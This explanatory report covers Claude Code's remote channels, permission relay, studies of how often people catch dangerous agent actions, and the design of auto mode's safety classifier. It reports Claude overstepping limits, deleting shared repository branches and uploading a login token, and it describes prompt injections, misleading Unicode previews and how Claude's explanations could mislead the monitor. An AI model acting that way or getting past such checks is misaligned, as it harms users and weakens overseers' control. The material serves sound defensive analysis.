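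Fakechat is for trying out channels. When the user types a question about the current folder into the browser page, the question appears in the terminal with the source "fakechat", and Claude's reply comes back to the page. The chat needs no outside account or token, so a failure points to Claude Code or the plugin, not Telegram.

To turn on an installed plugin, the user has to name it each time they start a session, with a command such as `claude --channels plugin:telegram@claude-plugins-official`. They can name several at once. During the preview, Claude Code accepts only plugins on a list that Anthropic maintains, unless an organisation has substituted its own list. The default list consists of the channel plugins in Anthropic's official collection, not those in the community collection. If the user names a plugin that isn't on the list, Claude Code starts normally and shows a notice on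 the startup screen explaining the problem.

The development option, `--dangerously-load-development-channels`, skips the list for channels that people build themselves. Its name suggests that Anthropic considers it risky. Claude Code's built-in help omits both this option and `--channels` while the feature is in preview.

Anthropic is still rolling channels out gradually and warns that the protocol may change. The Decoder reported that at launch, users had to log in with a Claude account and could not use API keys, the credentials developers use to pay for Claude by usage. Channels now accept keys from Anthropic's developer console, but they still don't work for customers who get Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

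Channels also don't yet work with the newest version of MCP. When a server connects to Claude Code, the two agree on a protocol version. If they agree on the 28 July 2026 revision and Claude Code is using its newer MCP software, the server can't register as a channel. Updating a working channel could therefore stop its messages from arriving.

### A first test, and faults that appeared later

MacStories tried the Telegram channel for a few hours on the evening Anthropic announced it, two days after testing Dispatch on its launch day. Its *First Look* describes three tasks, all of which worked. Claude built an iPhone app and installed it wirelessly on the phone the reviewer was chatting from. It also listed 83 saved articles with a particular tag, and it transcribed podcast audio, tidied the text and sent the resulting files to the phone.

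This result is much better than the roughly even odds MacStories had given Dispatch, but the two tests aren't really comparable. The reviewer chose jobs they already did on the Mac, at least two of them with existing command-line tools, while many of the Dispatch tasks involved ordinary apps. The reviewer also ran Claude Code with bypass permissions, which removes most permission prompts, because permission relay didn't exist yet.

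The MacStories reviewer found the setup "a little fiddly" and had to go back and install Bun. Claude could receive images through Telegram, which helped with debugging an app, but it could not receive voice messages. The reviewer preferred Remote Control in some cases because it gave a better view of the session and could handle permission prompts, but still welcomed channels because OpenClaw had shown that many people like to direct an agent from a familiar chat app.

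A few hours of testing can't show whether a channel stays connected for days, and Anthropic's release notes suggest that staying connected was a problem. On 13 April, Anthropic fixed a fault that had caused Team and Enterprise users' channels to deliver the first message and then silently lose the rest. A quick trial would have missed it, because the first message worked. On 25 March, Anthropic had fixed a more obvious fault, in which Claude Code could show a message on first launch after an upgrade saying that channels were not available.

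A channel sends its protocol messages over standard output, the stream that programs normally print to, so a stray line of debugging text can end up among them. Such a line could make the whole session hang. The 13 April release was meant to close the connection instead, but it did so after even a single stray line, and Anthropic corrected that two days later. The fault affected every MCP server that communicates with Claude Code over standard output, including channels.

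Anthropic says a later release fixed channel connections that dropped when the user visited the screen for managing agents and came back, or used `/bg`, `/tui` or `/update`. The `/bg` command appears to move a session to the background. If so, before the fix, a user who put a session in the background to keep its channel running all day could have disconnected the channel.

The most detailed account of a fault comes from 3koozy (2026), a GitHub user outside the company, who proposed a repair to the Telegram plugin on 12 April in *fix(telegram): retry polling on all errors, not just 409 Conflict*. The plugin retried only after the error Telegram returns when another program is already polling for the same bot. After any other network error, such as a brief loss of connection, it stopped polling for good. The plugin kept running and Claude could still send messages, but nothing the user wrote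 in Telegram reached the session.

This failure is confusing because Claude might send a progress report, which makes the channel look healthy, but the user's reply would never reach Claude.

3koozy monitored a stalled plugin for ten seconds, and it made no requests to the operating system. It also had no open connection to Telegram. With the repair, the plugin stayed connected for more than three hours and recovered from errors without help. The evidence for this fault is strong, although the test ran on only one Linux setup. The proposal mentions more than 65 open reports of channels that could send but not receive, but it gives the polling fault as only one of the causes, so not all of those reports are evidence for it.

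The second cause that 3koozy described was in Claude Code. After about two to three hours, Claude Code stopped showing incoming messages even though the plugin was still polling and passing them on, so repairing the plugin wouldn't have helped. The timing doesn't match the Team and Enterprise fault that Anthropic fixed the next day, which began after the first message.

Anthropic didn't adopt the proposal. The request was closed, with an automatic reply that only Anthropic's staff can contribute to the repository. Anthropic may have since fixed either fault on its own. Users can test for both by messaging the bot after a few hours and waiting for an answer. Receiving a message that Claude sends first shows only that outgoing messages work.

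## Approving an agent's actions from a phone

Claude can receive a task and still stop halfway because it needs permission for the next step. Dispatch and channels can both send the permission prompt to the user's phone. They differ most in what happens when nobody answers.

How many prompts a user gets depends on the session's settings. In auto mode, a classifier makes most approval decisions, so prompts mainly go to people who have chosen to approve actions themselves.

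### Ten minutes to answer in Dispatch

When a child task needs permission for a step such as running a command or writing a file outside its workspace, Dispatch forwards the request to the user. According to Anthropic, if the user doesn't respond within ten minutes, Dispatch denies the request and the task continues without that action.

Someone who is driving or in a meeting may not be able to respond within ten minutes. Prompts can also arrive in quick succession. The Product Compass author had to approve folder access separately for each child task, so one message that starts three tasks could produce three prompts.

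The user can choose to always allow some tools, but Claude can ask before every call to a tool marked as needing a person's approval, whatever the user chose earlier. If nobody is available to ask, the software can refuse the call.

A refused step does the most damage when later steps depend on it. Suppose a user asks Claude to back up a customer spreadsheet to another folder and then remove the duplicate rows. Claude needs permission to write to the other folder, and the user misses the prompt. Claude might notice that it has no backup and stop, but Dispatch doesn't force it to, so it could edit the only copy. It is safer to include the condition in the original message, for example by telling Claude not to edit the spreadsheet unless the backup worked.

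### Permission relay in a channel

A channel can forward permission prompts only if its developer has added permission relay. The channel must be two-way, since the answer comes back through it, and must declare a second capability, `claude/channel/permission`. Since version 2.1.234, Claude Code sends these prompts only to servers it has registered as channels for that session, so an organisation that blocks channels also blocks relay.

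Suppose the programmer in the café has asked for a fix to the payment bug, and Claude wants to run a shell command. Claude Code opens the usual prompt in the terminal and starts the relay at the same time. Anthropic divides the relay into four steps:

1. Claude Code creates a short request ID and sends it to the channel with details of the action.
2. The channel posts the prompt and the ID in the chat app.
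3. The programmer replies with yes or no and the ID.
4. The channel turns the reply into a verdict, which Claude Code applies only if the ID matches an open request.

The terminal prompt stays active throughout, and only the first answer counts. If a colleague at the desk allows the command while the programmer is still reading, the programmer's reply has no effect.

Claude Code sends the approval request directly to the channel, and the channel picks out the user's reply instead of passing it to Claude as a message. Claude doesn't handle the answer, so it can't misread a "no" as a "yes".

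With Anthropic's sample code from May, the prompt on the phone would look something like this:

```text
Claude wants to run Bash: Run the payment tests

Reply "yes fkqwm" or "no fkqwm"
```

Bash is the tool Claude uses for shell commands. The sample code also accepts "y" and "n", and it ignores capitalization because phones often add capital letters. If a reply has no ID, such as a plain "yes" or "approve it", the channel passes it to Claude as an ordinary message and the prompt stays open. That message then presumably waits in the queue until somebody answers the prompt properly.

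If the user types the wrong ID, Claude Code drops the answer without showing an error. From the café, either mistake looks like a slow session, as would the Telegram fault that 3koozy reported.

Each relayed answer applies to a single tool call, so five similar commands need five replies, each with a different ID. At the desk, the user can often tell Claude Code to stop asking about similar actions, but they can't do that with a relayed "yes".

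### Why each prompt has an ID

The ID ties an answer to one prompt. If the programmer's phone loses its signal, a "yes" meant for a test run could arrive after Claude has asked to delete a folder. Because the "yes" carries the test run's ID, it can't approve the deletion.

Each ID is five random lowercase letters. Anthropic leaves out "l", which is easy to mistake for a 1 or a capital I on a phone, so there are 25^5 = 9,765,625 possible IDs. The user can learn the ID only from the channel, because the terminal prompt doesn't show it.

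Random IDs can repeat. Among *n* prompts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 9,765,625 chance of matching. A session with 100 prompts has 4,950 pairs and about a 0.05% chance of a repeat. A session with 1,000 prompts has 499,500 pairs and about a 5% chance. Even the thousandth prompt has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching an earlier one.

If two prompts have the same ID, Claude Code ignores every channel answer with that ID, because a late reply to the first prompt could otherwise approve the second. The user then has to answer at the terminal, which could be hours away, and the phone doesn't show why the answer was ignored. This is most likely in a session that stays open for weeks.

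### What the approver sees

Claude Code sends the channel the ID, the name of the tool, a description of the action and a preview of the tool's input. The channel's developer decides which of these to show.

This choice matters because the description of a shell command is Claude's own summary, if Claude wrote one. Anthropic's sample code from May posts the description and leaves out the preview, so the programmer in the café would read "Run the payment tests" and approve the command without seeing it. If a prompt injection had led Claude to describe a harmful command as a test run, the message would look the same. Anyone who plans to approve commands through a channel should check that it shows the preview.

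Before version 2.1.211, which Anthropic released on 15 July, Claude Code cut the preview to 200 characters. A shell command can chain several commands, so one that began with 200 characters of ordinary test options could end by deleting a folder, and the approver would see only the test options.

Claude Code now sends up to 3,500 characters in full. For longer text, it sends the start and the end, with a marker in between that gives the number of missing characters. The limit applies separately to each part of the input, so the path where Claude would save a file is still shown when the file is long.

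This is a big improvement, although the missing middle could still contain something harmful. The marker at least shows that text is missing, and refusing is the safe answer if that text could matter. Claude Code is stricter in some places when the user is at the computer. Since August it has withheld the "don't ask again" option when it can't display an action in full, and since 30 October it hasn't let users approve a call from its list of recently blocked actions unless they can read the whole call, according to Anthropic's changelog. Anthropic describes no such rule for relayed prompts.

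Long previews are also harder to read on a phone. A 3,500-character text is roughly as long as 600 words of prose and takes several screens of scrolling.

#### Misleading characters

Ishikawa (2026) explains in *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211* that, before that version, some characters could make a relayed preview misleading by changing how text looked without changing what the computer did with it. Ishikawa works for Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's products.

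One kind of character reverses the direction of the text that follows. If an attacker puts it before the last six characters of `invoicefdp.sh`, the name appears as `invoicehs.pdf`. The approver sees a PDF, but the file is a script that can run commands. Other characters are invisible or look like quotation marks. The preview uses quotation marks to separate the parts of the input, so a false one could make an attacker's text look like a separate, harmless part.

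Claude Code now neutralises these characters and look-alikes of angle brackets. It also reduces every run of spaces or line breaks to a single space. Padding is a particular problem on a phone, where a few dozen blank lines can push the harmful end of a command off the screen. The drawback is that a multi-line script can arrive as one dense paragraph.

The terminal's approval dialog had a similar weakness. Tabs or invisible characters could hide part of a command, so someone at the desk could also have approved a command without seeing all of it. Anthropic (2026) fixed this fault in August.

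#### Passwords and keys

A relayed prompt passes through the chat company's servers and can stay in the chat history. If a command contains an API key, anyone who later gets into the chat could copy it. Claude Code therefore replaces credentials it recognises, such as API keys and personal access tokens, with `[REDACTED]`. According to Anthropic, this began with version 2.1.234, released on 17 August.

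Masking can also hide too much. In *Claude Code v2.1.234 Major Updates*, Ishikawa (2026) describes the change as a fix that stopped masking from hiding commands, file paths and destinations from the approver, which suggests that some form of masking was already in place. Claude Code now never masks text that contains shell syntax or the characters of a path or web address. If Claude tries to upload a file using an access token, the programmer should see which file is being sent and where, but not the token.

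Some secrets still reach the channel unmasked, such as ordinary passwords, which Claude Code can't recognise because they have no standard prefix. Ishikawa writes that large private keys (long blocks of text that prove a computer's identity) remain fully masked, but Anthropic's reference lists them among the secrets that aren't masked. It is safer to assume Anthropic's reference is right and keep private keys out of commands that might need approval.

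### Prompts that stay in the terminal

Relay covers permission prompts for tool calls, such as shell commands and file edits. Prompts to trust a project folder or approve a new MCP server appear only in the terminal.

These questions usually come up when a user first opens a project, so the user can answer them before leaving. They cause more trouble when a script starts sessions in new folders while nobody is at the computer. The session could stop at the trust question before doing any work, and the user's phone would show nothing.

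### Approving apps for computer use

Approving a relayed prompt allows one action. When Claude operates the screen, the user instead approves a whole app, and Claude can take any number of actions in it until the approval expires. For example, a user who approves an email app so that Claude can look up an address also allows Claude to write and send messages.

The first time Claude needs an app, the user can allow it for the session or deny it. In a Claude Code session that Dispatch started, though, approval expires after 30 minutes and Claude has to ask again. A two-hour task that uses the same app throughout would need about four approvals. Anthropic doesn't say whether the ten-minute limit applies to these prompts. If it does and the user misses the third prompt, Claude could do half the job in the app and then carry on without it.

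According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the approval prompt in the terminal version of computer use shows which apps Claude would use, any extra permissions such as clipboard access, and how many other apps Claude will hide while it works. Dispatch uses the desktop version, which has the same underlying software and also shows how much control Claude will get.

Anthropic sets the level of control by type of app, and users can't change it. The table combines Anthropic's access levels with the warnings that appear in the terminal version on a Mac.

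| Type of app | What Claude can do after approval | Extra warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers and trading platforms | See the app in screenshots | None |
| Terminals and code editors | Click and scroll, but not type or use keyboard shortcuts | Equivalent to shell access |
| Finder, the Mac's file manager | Click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts | Can read or write any file |
| System Settings | The same as Finder | Can change system settings |
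| Everything else | The same as Finder | None |

Fixed levels protect users from some of the mistakes they make when approving in a hurry. If a user taps "allow" for a trading platform, Claude still can't place a trade through the screen, because it can only look at the platform. The warning about terminals is justified even though Claude can't type in them, because one click in a code editor may run a whole program.

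The last row is the weak point because Claude gets the same full control, with no extra warning, over everything from a calculator to an accounting program. The user can add sensitive apps to a list of denied apps before leaving, and Claude Desktop then rejects requests for them without asking. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still affect a denied app indirectly through an allowed one. For example, Claude could use Finder to move a file that the accounting program needs.

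On recent versions of macOS, Claude also asks for permission the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen and can't run in the background, according to Anthropic.

### When nobody answers

On 6 November, Anthropic added a setting called `denyInsteadOfPrompting` that keeps Claude Code sessions from waiting for approval. When it is on, Claude Code refuses any tool call that would otherwise wait at a permission prompt, and Claude continues its turn.

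| Setup | What happens to an unanswered prompt | What the user may come back to |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | Dispatch refuses the action after ten minutes, and the task continues | A finished task with a step missing |
| Channel without relay | The session waits for an answer in the terminal | Work that stopped at the prompt |
| Channel with relay | The session waits for an answer from the phone or the terminal | Work that stopped at the prompt |
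| Claude Code with `denyInsteadOfPrompting` | No prompt opens. Claude Code refuses the action at once, and Claude continues | A finished task with a step missing |

A session waiting for approval is easy to recognise, and it can't build later steps on a step that never happened. But it can sit idle for an afternoon, and any channel messages that arrive in the meantime have to wait too.

Continuing works better than waiting when the parts of a job don't depend on each other. If Claude is summarising five reports and can't get permission to open one, the user still gets summaries of the other four. Waiting is clearly better for the spreadsheet and its backup.

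The new setting gives the user no time to answer. Relay is probably useless in that session, because Claude Code forwards a prompt only when one opens. The setting suits someone who has already allowed everything the task should need and wants Claude to work without any other permissions.

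## How often people catch a dangerous action

A permission prompt protects the user only if the person answering it notices when an action is dangerous. Anthropic tested how often people do for the August 2026 announcement that made auto mode the default in Claude Code. People refused a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

### One dangerous command per tester

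Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for what the testers believed was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

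The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands and auto mode caught 937. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
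| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 943. That is only six more than the classifier caught by itself, a rise from 89.0% to 89.6%, but 800 more than the person caught without it.

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode's classifier blocked, but only about 5% of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands, not 6. Some commands may have been hard for both to recognise, but the announcement doesn't list them.

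The total of 943 also depends on a person being able to add refusals but not overrule the classifier. The testers approved 85% of the commands that auto mode blocked. They might have been more careful if they had known from the prompt that a safety check had already flagged the command, but Anthropic didn't test that.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, not the same person over time. Testers who clicked fast may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the drop. Anthropic doesn't say how the study chose the moment for the swap or how many testers were in each group.

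### Why people stop reading the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. After fifty harmless prompts, reading the next one feels like wasted effort, and it usually is. Approving also lets the work continue, so people benefit from the habit until a dangerous command comes up.

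Researchers knew about this problem long before AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews older work on automation and explains that reliable machines can make the people supervising them complacent. People who no longer do the work themselves can also fall "out of the loop", so they understand less of what the system is doing and are less able to step in when it fails.

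Something similar seems to happen in real software teams. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, though better agents could explain some of it. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period.

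Sending a reviewer more requests can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. The reviewer in the second system checks more actions, but the routine ones use up attention needed for the dangerous one. This result comes from a model, not an experiment with people.

### What users approve in ordinary work

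Anthropic found that people approve 97% of permission prompts in everyday use of Claude Code. In March it had put the figure at 93%, and it doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone can't show how often people catch dangerous actions. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones has an approval rate of 99.9%, while someone who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. It would be hard to tell the two apart from usage data.

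Dangerous actions do seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million tool calls made through the API, which developers use to build their own products on Claude. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If Claude Code is similar, users who refuse 3% of prompts are refusing some safe ones too, probably because they often don't like how Claude is going about a task. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are likely to be for safe, routine commands. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention, since every tester had something to refuse.

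Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, a much higher rate than for individual permission prompts. They often reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger. It does suggest that they think harder about a single decision on a whole task than about each in a long series of shell commands. Someone about to leave their desk may be better protected by reading Claude's plan first than by trying to read every prompt while they're out.

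Many people skip some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass permissions mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python. An interpreter can run any program, so allowing all Python commands is almost the same as allowing everything.

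*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because it would otherwise have prompted them hundreds of times per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often skipping prompts causes damage.

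Anthropic's approval figures date from before auto mode became the default. People who still answer prompts may be more careful than average, because many chose to keep the prompts.

### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt Claude more often. Anthropic studied people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

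More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

This is plausible, but Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings pushed beginners towards approving each action. Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. People most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by interruptions because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate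 on their hardest tasks doubled.

Watching works only if the user can see what is happening. A programmer at their desk might notice Claude editing the wrong folder and stop it within seconds. With Dispatch, the same programmer gets the outcome without a list of steps, so their skill at spotting such mistakes is of little use. That skill is more useful with Remote Control, which shows the whole session on the phone, but the user still has to be looking.

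*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, suggests that software practitioners decide how closely to monitor an agent based on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and practical matters such as time and fatigue. A person who is travelling or in a meeting has less time to monitor it, however risky the task is.

### Independent studies

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated its test, but several independent studies from 2026 measured how well people supervise agents.

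Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

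Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes left a bug the supplied checks didn't catch. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with an agent that an attacker had turned against them, and counted how many noticed.

| Study | What people had a chance to catch | How much they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% of commands |
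| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Unsafe requests, which were half of the total | 45% of unsafe requests |
| Hossain and colleagues, best prompt | The same kinds of request | 76% of unsafe requests |
| Yan, approving every action | Actions beyond the user's request, 7 out of 18 | 60% of those actions |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden bugs in finished code | 39% of tasks with a hidden bug |
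| Li and colleagues | An agent that was deceiving them | 8.6% of participants noticed |

These results vary so much partly because the tasks were different. The share of requests that were unsafe probably matters too. When half of all requests are unsafe, people soon learn to watch for them, but Anthropic's testers had little reason to expect any. Ordinary work is closer to Anthropic's setup in this respect. The independent approval studies were also too short to produce the fatigue that Anthropic reported after 50 prompts. Yan's participants made 18 decisions at most, and those who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each.

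Yan's result also depends on what counts as a mistake. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action themselves, 30 let the agent call the airport unasked to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged each action by its likely consequences, which is sensible even when the action falls outside the task as the study defined it.

#### Flagged actions

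In another of Yan's groups, an AI model reviewed every action first and sent the doubtful ones to the participant. It sent all seven actions that went beyond the request, and participants approved them 46% of the time. This shows how much protection a system can lose when a model spots a problem but leaves the decision to a person. It doesn't show that people ignore warnings, because the prompt described each action neutrally.

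A third group wrote standing rules before the simulated day began. For most categories they chose "ask", which left the decision for later. They saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but this didn't make them stricter, and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. This comparison is less reliable than the others because participants' own rules determined which actions they saw, and Yan recruited some participants only for this group.

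#### What the prompt shows

Hossain and colleagues found that the contents of a prompt can greatly affect how often people approve unsafe requests. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. Also explaining how the earlier steps led to the current request reduced it to 24%, though this last drop could be due to chance. Decisions with this fullest prompt took about twice as long as with the short description.

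A channel's developer makes a similar choice between a description and the exact details when deciding whether to show the preview in a relayed prompt. Even the preview can't show a problem that began several steps earlier. In one of the study's examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so someone reading only the last request has no reason to refuse it.

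#### Confidence without accuracy

People often don't know when they have missed something. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who missed a hidden bug still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference to how many bugs the programmers caught, but skill in Python did.

Seeing an obvious failure made programmers more likely to fix a hidden bug, but only briefly. They fixed the bug in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task that had visibly failed, and in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. There were few cases, but the results fit the idea that each success makes the next check seem less necessary.

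A better display doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that their new interface for reviewing an agent's work helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people and agents on websites designed to manipulate users, for example by hiding terms or preselecting an option. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when supervising an agent. But they also had more to keep track of, and their narrow focus made them less aware of the manipulation.

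### How much weight Anthropic's figures can bear

Anthropic had an interest in this result. It published the study to support a new default that lets Claude work for longer, and reported in the same announcement that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic also built the classifier, and if the dangerous commands resembled those the classifier was designed to stop, 89% would be too high an estimate of auto mode's performance elsewhere.

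This wouldn't explain why people did so badly. With more than a thousand testers, the sampling error is only about plus or minus two percentage points, so any serious error has to come from the setup. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused. A fair comparison needs those figures, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who blogs about AI tools, accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He mainly doubted how well auto mode resists attacks. He pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

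A stronger objection is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose own customer database is at risk might read more carefully than someone paid to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful, but they may also have assumed that nothing in a study could do real harm. Their skills are also unclear, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text and developers in a chart. Someone who doesn't recognise a dangerous command can miss it even when they aren't tired.

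Evidence from real work suggests that people still miss dangerous actions when they have something at stake. The reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* were working on real projects and still became more lenient. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to either mode, so the difference could partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

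It is also not always clear which actions a careful reviewer should refuse. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, they agreed only moderately about which were risky (a score of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Anthropic avoided most of this problem by using commands it considered clearly dangerous, so the low catch rate is more worrying.

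Typical users probably miss most of the rare dangerous commands they see, although the share they catch in everyday work could be well above or below 13.6%. An average also doesn't describe the people who read every prompt. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

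### Approvals given on a phone

No published study appears to have compared how often people catch dangerous actions when reviewing approval requests on a phone versus at a desk. The nearest evidence suggests they would do no better on a phone, and perhaps worse.

Checking is harder on a phone. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the participants who did best could see the user's instructions and the earlier steps, but a relayed prompt shows only one tool call. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent almost twice as long on tasks where they fixed the hidden bug as on those where they missed it. Someone checking their phone in a queue may not have that much time or be able to open the code.

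Being away also makes it harder to remember what the agent was doing. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave an agent running while they did something else, but they found the long record of its actions cumbersome when they came back. When they worked on three tasks at once, they and the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 completed attempts to calculate the savings from an aquarium pass, even though they were at a computer with the full record available.

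There are some reasons to expect better results on a phone. At the desk, a prompt blocks work that the user wants to continue, and approving it is the quickest way to clear it. A user who is out can ignore the prompt, and neither Dispatch nor a channel treats silence as approval.

Permission relay also requires the user to type a five-letter code, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking a button. Li and colleagues found that effective warnings interrupt people and make the danger easy to check. The code interrupts users but doesn't make the danger easier to check, so they could get into the habit of copying the code without reading the command.

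Prompts may also come too rarely for fatigue to build up. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A user who gets two prompts in an afternoon may behave more like a tester at the start of a session, but even those testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. The testers had also been following the work, while someone who gets a prompt on a train may have forgotten the task.

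## Automatic checks that stand in for an absent user

In auto mode, the classifier that answers for the user is a second AI model. Anthropic released the mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026, a week after Dispatch, and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July.

Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to stop what it calls overeager behaviour, in which Claude understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. Its internal log of such cases includes one in which Claude deleted branches from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another in which Claude uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. The classifier should also stop honest mistakes, prompt injections and a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had real examples of overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, so it tuned the classifier for those two.

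### The path of an action

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code goes through these steps and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. It checks the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule opens a permission prompt and an allow rule lets the action run.
2. It lets Claude read files and edit those in the working folder without review.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. A fast filter first answers yes or no without any reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt.
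4. If the filter flags the action, the model gets the same material again and reasons about it before giving a final answer.

Edits in the project folder skip review because programmers can usually undo them with version control. The exceptions are edits to files that could run commands later or change Claude's own settings. For example, a line added to a shell startup file runs the next time someone opens a terminal, so Claude Code sends that edit to the classifier even when the file is in the project.

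Auto mode also suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands. Narrower rules stay in force, and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that a destructive command matching one of them can run without being checked. The `classifyAllShell` setting prevents this by sending every shell command to the classifier, which makes Claude a little slower.

Before Claude reads a web page, a file or the output of a command, a separate probe on Anthropic's servers checks the text for attempts to hijack the agent. If the probe finds one, it adds a warning but still passes the text to Claude, so the classifier has to catch any harmful action that follows.

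### What the classifier gets to read

The classifier gets the user's messages, Claude's tool calls and the standing instructions in CLAUDE.md. Claude Code removes Claude's explanations because they could mislead the classifier. For example, Claude might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a folder was definitely Claude's own. Without those explanations, the classifier has to compare the action with what the user asked for.

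Claude Code also removes tool results from the classifier's input, since an attacker's text would arrive in them. Suppose a file tells Claude to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and Claude tries to do it. The classifier never reads the file, but it still rejects the action because the user didn't ask Claude to send passwords to a stranger.

Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs for the classifier. When it also got Claude's explanations and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions. When it got only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

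A drawback of the chosen design is that if Claude cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts from sources that Claude doesn't control. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. According to Anthropic, it also checks whether a shared repository is public before a push uploads code to it.

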